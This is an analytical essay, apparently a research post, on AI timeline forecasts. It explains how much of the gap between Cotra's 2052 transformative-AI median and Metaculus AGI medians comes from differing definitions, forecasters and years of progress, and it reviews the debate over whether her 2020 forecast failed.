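However, adding the medians exaggerates the inconsistency. The forecasters gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would take more than about six years to follow weak AGI, and this possibility of a longer delay pushes the overall median for superintelligence later. If the delay doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, superintelligence is at least 50% likely by about six years after the date when weak AGI reaches 67% probability, because 0.67 × 0.75 is about 0.50. For example, if weak AGI reached 67% probability in 2055, the median for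 superintelligence could be anywhere between 2042 and 2061. The published medians could then be consistent with strong AGI arriving before superintelligence.

A smaller inconsistency is harder to explain this way. The median delay after weak AGI is six months for the question with stricter criteria, which include designing robots that beat people at sports and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median is 14 months for the question that requires only superhuman answers to virtually all questions of interest, or superhuman ability in virtually all activities of interest. Forecasters who had compared the criteria should have given the stricter question the longer delay. However, the difference is only eight months, and the two questions may have had different forecasters.

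The XPT follow-up survey gives better evidence that an outcome's name affects forecasts. Respondents gave growth above 15% a higher probability when the survey called it "transformative AI" than when it described only GDP, even though the GDP question allowed 30 more years. Some may have answered based on their own idea of "transformative AI", without checking the growth rate in the definition. The effect was small among superforecasters, whose two answers differed by less than one percentage point.

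Metaculus scores its users on the written criteria, which gives them a reason to be more careful. That reason is weak for questions that may stay open for decades, such as the one on world GDP.

Those who report forecasts can misread the wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after criticism. The expected share can be very different from the probability. If every expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, they all expect the other 77% to choose something else.

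People can also misreport a forecast by repeating its date without the condition attached to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming that this happens, was 2050. These figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would give too early a date.

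When forecasters read definitions carelessly, the gap between their forecasts for two definitions can be too small or too large. If many Metaculus users answer both AGI questions with the same private idea of AGI in mind, the two medians will be closer together than the criteria justify. People may also give different forecasts for the same event if they respond to names such as "transformative AI" rather than to the definitions.

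## How much of the gap in dates the definitions explain

Cotra's forecast of 2052 is about 21 years later than the current median on the strong AGI question, 8 November 2030. Part of the gap is due to the two forecasts being for different events. The rest is due to six years of AI progress that Cotra hadn't seen and to disagreement that would remain even if both forecasts were for the same event.

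### Splitting a gap into two effects

Suppose that Anna and Ben each have a date in mind for two events. The dates are invented.

| Forecaster | AI passes the tests | AI transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2030 | 2050 |
| Ben | 2035 | 2040 |

Anna publishes only her date for the tests, and Ben only his date for the transformation. A reader sees 2030 and 2040, a gap of ten years, which has two parts:

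gap = definition effect + source effect

If the reader asks Anna for her other date, the definition effect is 20 years, from 2030 to 2050. The source effect is −10 years, because Ben expects the transformation ten years before she does. If the reader asks Ben instead, the definition effect is five years, from 2035 to 2040. The source effect is also five years, because Ben expects AI to pass the tests five years later than Anna does. In both cases the effects add up to the ten-year gap, but the definitions explain twice the gap with Anna's dates and half of it with Ben's. Ben also looks more optimistic than Anna in the first case and more pessimistic in the second.

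The two answers agree only if Anna and Ben would leave the same number of years between the events, and real forecasters often don't. The definition effects below come from Metaculus because its users have dated both kinds of event, while Cotra doesn't appear to have dated the Metaculus tests.

The comparison also requires dates from the same period. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 was five years earlier than the strong AGI median from February 2022, but ten years later than the one from October 2022. Anyone who compares her 2020 figure with a current Metaculus median mistakes the effect of what forecasters have learned since 2020 for disagreement with Cotra.

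### February 2022: an earlier date for the harder event

On 28 February 2022, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was 2055, and Cotra's published median for transformative AI was about 2050. Most people consider transformative AI the harder standard, so the definitions alone should have made Cotra's date later, but it was five years earlier. If Metaculus users would have put transformative AI d years after an AI passing the strong AGI tests, the definition effect was d years and the source effect was −(5 + d) years, which is larger and in the opposite direction.

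Metaculus had no question on transformative AI until 2023, so d has to come from its growth questions. The Metaculus essay on those forecasts gives two candidates. Users expected 25% growth a median of 3.6 years after strong AGI, assuming both happened. That would put transformative AI at about 2059, nine years after Cotra's date. Their median for the first year of 30% growth was 2127, which is 77 years after Cotra's date.

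The nine-year figure is probably too small, because it ignores futures in which AGI never produces such growth. The 77-year figure is probably too large, because it requires the economy to actually grow by 30%, while Cotra's definition depends only on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable. The range is too wide to be an estimate, but at either end Cotra expected faster progress than Metaculus users did.

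Cotra's own view had probably already moved by February. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced her new median on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and Cotra described the change as gradual. If her actual median in February was 2045, for example, the source effect was five years larger.

### Whether new wording caused the fall in 2022

By 31 October 2022 the strong AGI median was 2040, 15 years earlier than in February. The question's wording has changed at least twice, so a revision might explain the drop.

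The essay's summary of the criteria in February 2022 lists the same four kinds of test that the question had in 2025, so a revision during 2022 is unlikely to have removed one. Somebody could still have changed a threshold, but the two benchmarks probably did not delay the date, so easing them would have made little difference.

The weak question is a useful comparison.

| Forecast | February 2022 | October 2022 | Change |
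|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | 2042 | 2028 | 14 years earlier |
| Metaculus, strong AGI question | 2055 | 2040 | 15 years earlier |
| Cotra, transformative AI | About 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |

In February, forecasters' dates for the weak and strong lists were only 13 years apart. To take 15 years off the strong question's date, a revision would have had to make its list easier than the weak list seemed at the time. The weak question is worded separately, and its median fell by almost as much. Cotra, who was forecasting neither list, also moved her date earlier.

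A change of wording therefore can't account for most of the fall. It is more likely that forecasters came to expect faster progress. According to Hadshar, some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran during the same months, cited impressive recent progress as a reason for early dates, while others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. New forecasters may also have moved the median, since Epoch AI counted only 314 people forecasting on the Metaculus AGI question that October, compared with about 1,900 on the strong question now.

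### October 2022: the same date for different events

Both medians were 2040, so the definition and source effects must have cancelled out. In February 2026, Metaculus users put transformative AI seven years after the strong AGI tests. If they had expected the same delay in 2022, their date for transformative AI would have been 2047, seven years later than Cotra's, even though the published dates matched.

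The direction of the definition effect is less certain here than in February, because Cotra had lowered her bar for transformative AI. By August 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough to set off a transformation. AI could automate that research without robots, but it would need one to build the model Ferrari on the strong list. Someone who considers robotics the slowest part of that list might expect Cotra's event first. On that view, the definition effect is negative and Cotra is the more cautious forecaster.

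The definition effect also depends on the choice of Metaculus question. On the same day in October, the median for the weak list was 2028, 12 years before Cotra's date. If Metaculus users would have dated transformative AI to 2047, the definition effect between the weak list and transformative AI was 19 years. The source effect is still −7 years, because it depends only on the two dates for transformative AI.

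### February 2026: the same date from different years

The Metaculus median for transformative AI was May 2040 in February 2026, which matches the 2040 median Cotra published three and a half years earlier for something also called transformative AI. The source effect seems to be zero if that difference in time is ignored. Over the same period, however, the strong AGI median moved from 2040 to April 2033. If Cotra's median had moved by the same seven years, it would have been about 2033.

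Her more recent forecasts concern other milestones. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave probabilities for three of them by the end of that year:

| Milestone | Probability by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress | 10% |
| One AI system outperforms the leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
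| AI systems and their machines could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |

These figures show how much the choice of definition changes Cotra's own forecast, in probability instead of years. Each milestone is half as likely to be reached by the deadline as the easier one before it. She expected that if the second milestone happened in 2026, it would probably be because AI had automated AI research in the middle of the year and then improved very quickly. In that case, the first two milestones would be only a few months apart.

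By March she thought some of the January forecasts were already out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she wrote that her predictions for software engineering felt "much too conservative".

The last milestone in the table, "self-sufficient AI", comes closest to supplying a newer median. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed it as a clearer target than AGI and thought it plausible within five to ten years. The AI population would have to run its own mines, chip factories and power plants, and repair its own robots. In a later conversation with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra considered it more likely than not within ten years, or by about 2036.

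Cotra described self-sufficiency as a fairly late milestone. If AI that reached it would also be transformative, her median for transformative AI is no later than 2036, at least four years before the Metaculus median. A self-sufficient AI population could in principle grow too slowly to count as transformative, but machines that can expand a whole industrial economy without human labour would probably meet the tenfold-growth definition. The source effect in 2026 is therefore probably not zero, and Cotra again expects faster progress than the Metaculus community.

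### From 2052 back to 2030

The table uses these figures to roughly divide the 21 years between Cotra's original date and the current strong AGI median. Each row changes as few things as the published forecasts allow.

| Step | Years earlier | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2052 to her 2040 | 12 | Two years of evidence, better modelling and a lower bar |
| Cotra's 2040 to the Metaculus median for TAI, May 2040 | 0 | The forecasters, and three and a half years of progress |
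| Metaculus, TAI to strong AGI, April 2033 | 7 | The definition |
| Strong AGI in February 2026 to October 2026 | 2 | Eight months of progress |

On these figures, the definition accounts for seven of the 21 years, or about a third. The zero in the second row is probably the result of two effects that cancel out. Metaculus users are more cautious than Cotra, which would make their date later, but they had seen three and a half more years of progress, which would make it earlier.

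Definitions could explain a larger share of the gap. In the earlier examples of a lower bar, changing the model's size and horizon shifted the date by six to ten years. If that much of Cotra's 12-year move counts as a change of definition, the total rises to between 13 and 17 of the 21 years. This count is generous, because she changed her view of what would cause a transformation, not her definition of one.

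The result also depends on which Metaculus question represents transformative AI. In February 2026 the median for 30% growth was October 2059, more than 26 years after the strong AGI median. Using the growth question in the third row makes the definition effect larger than the entire gap. The second row would have to be 20 years in the other direction, because Metaculus users expect such growth 20 years after Cotra's date for transformative AI. Cotra's definition falls somewhere between the growth question and Metaculus' transformative AI question. The growth question is closer to her threshold but requires the growth to happen, while the transformative AI question is closer to Karnofsky's idea of automated science.

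If Metaculus users are right about how the events relate, the definitions explain at least a third of the gap in dates, and possibly all of it. Someone who expects a transformation within a year of the tests would say the definitions explain almost none of it.

### Disagreement about a single event

Forecasters can differ by decades even when they use the same definition. In the online discussion *AI Timelines*, three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject estimated how long it would be until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13, and Ege Erdil's was 40.

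Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by as much about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Both accept that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks they also lack hands as capable as a person's, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to turn even a good prototype into a cheap, durable, mass-produced product. He cites sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't.

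Lee and Cotra would disagree less about the date of an easier event. Lee thinks AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Defining the event this way would therefore make his date at least ten years earlier. He estimates that such a society would still need tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough.

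These are differences in overall judgment. For compute-based forecasts, it is possible to look at the inputs one at a time.

#### Algorithms, hardware and spending

Cotra and Davidson assumed that affordable training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a review by John Crox of Epoch AI's data, it actually grew 10.7-fold. The starting point in 2020 was GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's median requirement was about 3 × 10^34. At a constant rate of growth, the wait is

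years = log(3 × 10^34 ÷ 10^23) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This is about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth, which gives 2041, and about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2031. Cotra's model reached 2052 instead of 2041 because spending in the model grows more slowly after 2025 and eventually reaches a limit. Real spending can't keep growing at its recent rate forever either, so 2031 is probably too early on these assumptions.

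Most of the error comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it actually improved by about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the remaining difference comes from companies training each model for longer, which neither forecast included.

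Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later research instead found that algorithms improved faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Her adjustment explains about 30% of the shortfall in her estimate, and the choice of study explains the rest. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

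When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI.

The tournament's superforecasters expected spending to grow even more slowly than Cotra did. Their median estimate for the most expensive training run of 2030 was $100 million, while Cotra's model had assumed $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model gives a median of about 2080 instead of about 2050 when it uses some of the superforecasters' inputs and keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement. This 30-year difference comes entirely from estimates of what developers could afford, because the definition and the compute requirement stayed the same.

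Researchers can measure all of these inputs each year, so forecasters who disagree about them should eventually converge.

#### The compute requirement

Nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI requires until someone builds it. Each new model that fails to transform the economy sets a lower limit, but so far the limit is low. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, it is now about 10^29 FLOP. That is above the median for Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, which she weighted at 5%, and several hundred times below the median for her short-horizon hypothesis.

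Astral Codex Ten draws the stronger conclusion that a planning horizon of seconds isn't enough for AGI, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon measures the wait for feedback during training, and a model that learns from short rounds of feedback may still complete long tasks. Success at hour-long tasks therefore doesn't show that short-horizon training is insufficient, and might even suggest that such training can achieve more than she thought.

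#### Who forecasts, and how

The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and the experts gave 45.5%. For 2100, the superforecasters gave 75% and the experts 85%. The two groups disagreed more about timing than about whether it would happen this century.

Discussion didn't reliably bring forecasters' dates closer together. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for AI passing the four tests shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%. Only nine specialists answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

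Forecasts also depend on whether the forecaster calculates a date or judges it directly. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.8% when asked directly about transformative AI. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since the direct question required actual growth and the model requires only affordable training. Hadshar warns against treating the model's output as the superforecasters' opinion, because they supplied only some of its inputs.

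In Epoch AI's review, the average of the judgment-based forecasts had a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the model-based forecasts, though Epoch AI combined the two groups with different formulas. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the people who made the judgments distrusted the models or would have used different inputs. A survey to settle this would have to ask the same people for every input and for their overall date, using one definition throughout.

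### Whether the 2020 forecast failed

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken AI timelines and let them guide its funding. His main example was Cotra's report, which he said put the median for AGI 30 years away. In a reply he called biologically anchored estimates "facially absurd and wrong". MIRI had sought funding from Open Philanthropy, so he wasn't a neutral observer, as he made clear.

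Barnett, who wrote several of the Metaculus questions, replied on 25 December that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, and quoted her definition. He thought that a median of about 2050 for tenfold growth was still reasonable and that nothing had falsified it. His own median was around 2045.

Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can yet call a forecast of AGI bad, because AGI hasn't arrived. This is nearly right for a median alone. Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, so its arrival that year wouldn't strictly refute the forecast, but it would favour a rival forecast of 50% over Cotra's by a factor of five. If 2031 passes without transformative AI, the evidence will favour Cotra's model by 90% to 50%, a factor of only 1.8. Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't depend on such results, because he thinks the method was invalid from the start. He also doesn't accept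 the model's small probability of early AGI as a defence, since he thinks it encouraged people to treat the danger as remote.

#### How people used the date in 2020 and 2021

Barnett is right about how Cotra presented her work. In May 2021 she said on the AXRP podcast that transformative AI would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She also wrote that she was inclined to treat the model's output as a rough estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, at least for dates 10 to 50 years ahead. Others were less careful. Epoch AI's review lists her figures in a column headed "TAI/AGI", and Astral Codex Ten calls her result an AGI timeline.

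However, Barnett's defence works only if AGI can arrive long before transformative AI, which depends on what AGI means. If AGI means passing the strong AGI tests, the defence is consistent with the Metaculus forecasts, because a person could accept the forecast date for the tests and still expect tenfold growth around 2050.

The definitions don't explain the gap if AGI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Hadshar quotes a passage in which Cotra calls this a stronger condition than transformative AI, since machines that only complement human workers could also be transformative. By her account, then, machines that meet the stronger condition would be transformative. If they arrive in 2032, her median will have been 20 years too late, even if laws keep them out of most workplaces and growth hardly changes.

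The purpose of the forecast also counts against Barnett. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI might become powerful enough to be dangerous, and used growth to describe that level of power. A funder who trusted the 2050 date would have been badly misled if dangerous systems arrived in 2030, whatever happened to growth afterwards.

It is less clear how far Open Philanthropy trusted Cotra's report. A commenter with some inside knowledge, writing on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020. The commenter denied that the organisation had tried to promote that view, and recalled that its other reports gave both longer and shorter timelines. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered people close to Open Philanthropy generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

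Yudkowsky's wider claim about researchers in Oxford has weaker support. Toby Ord, who worked there at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a 2017 exercise in which he and seven colleagues each drew a probability curve for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. Ord's account gives no shared definition of AGI, so some of the 55-year range may come from people imagining different events.

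#### What has already gone wrong

The calculation behind the 2050 date predicted when a training run of a given size would become affordable, but effective compute has grown about three times as fast each year as it assumed. This error doesn't depend on any definition of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, had criticized Cotra for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Using single values led her model to give less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

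Yudkowsky is therefore right about the error in that input, but he alleges a broader fault. Replacing the input with measured values gives dates near 2030, so the same method could have produced a much earlier forecast.

The original calculation can't support Barnett's 2045 date either. With compute growing this fast, someone who expects transformative AI around 2045 must think that it requires far more compute than Cotra's median, that compute growth will slow sharply, or that a brain-sized model wouldn't be enough to speed up economic growth tenfold. If transformative AI arrives around 2050, Cotra's date will have been right for reasons other than those her model gave.
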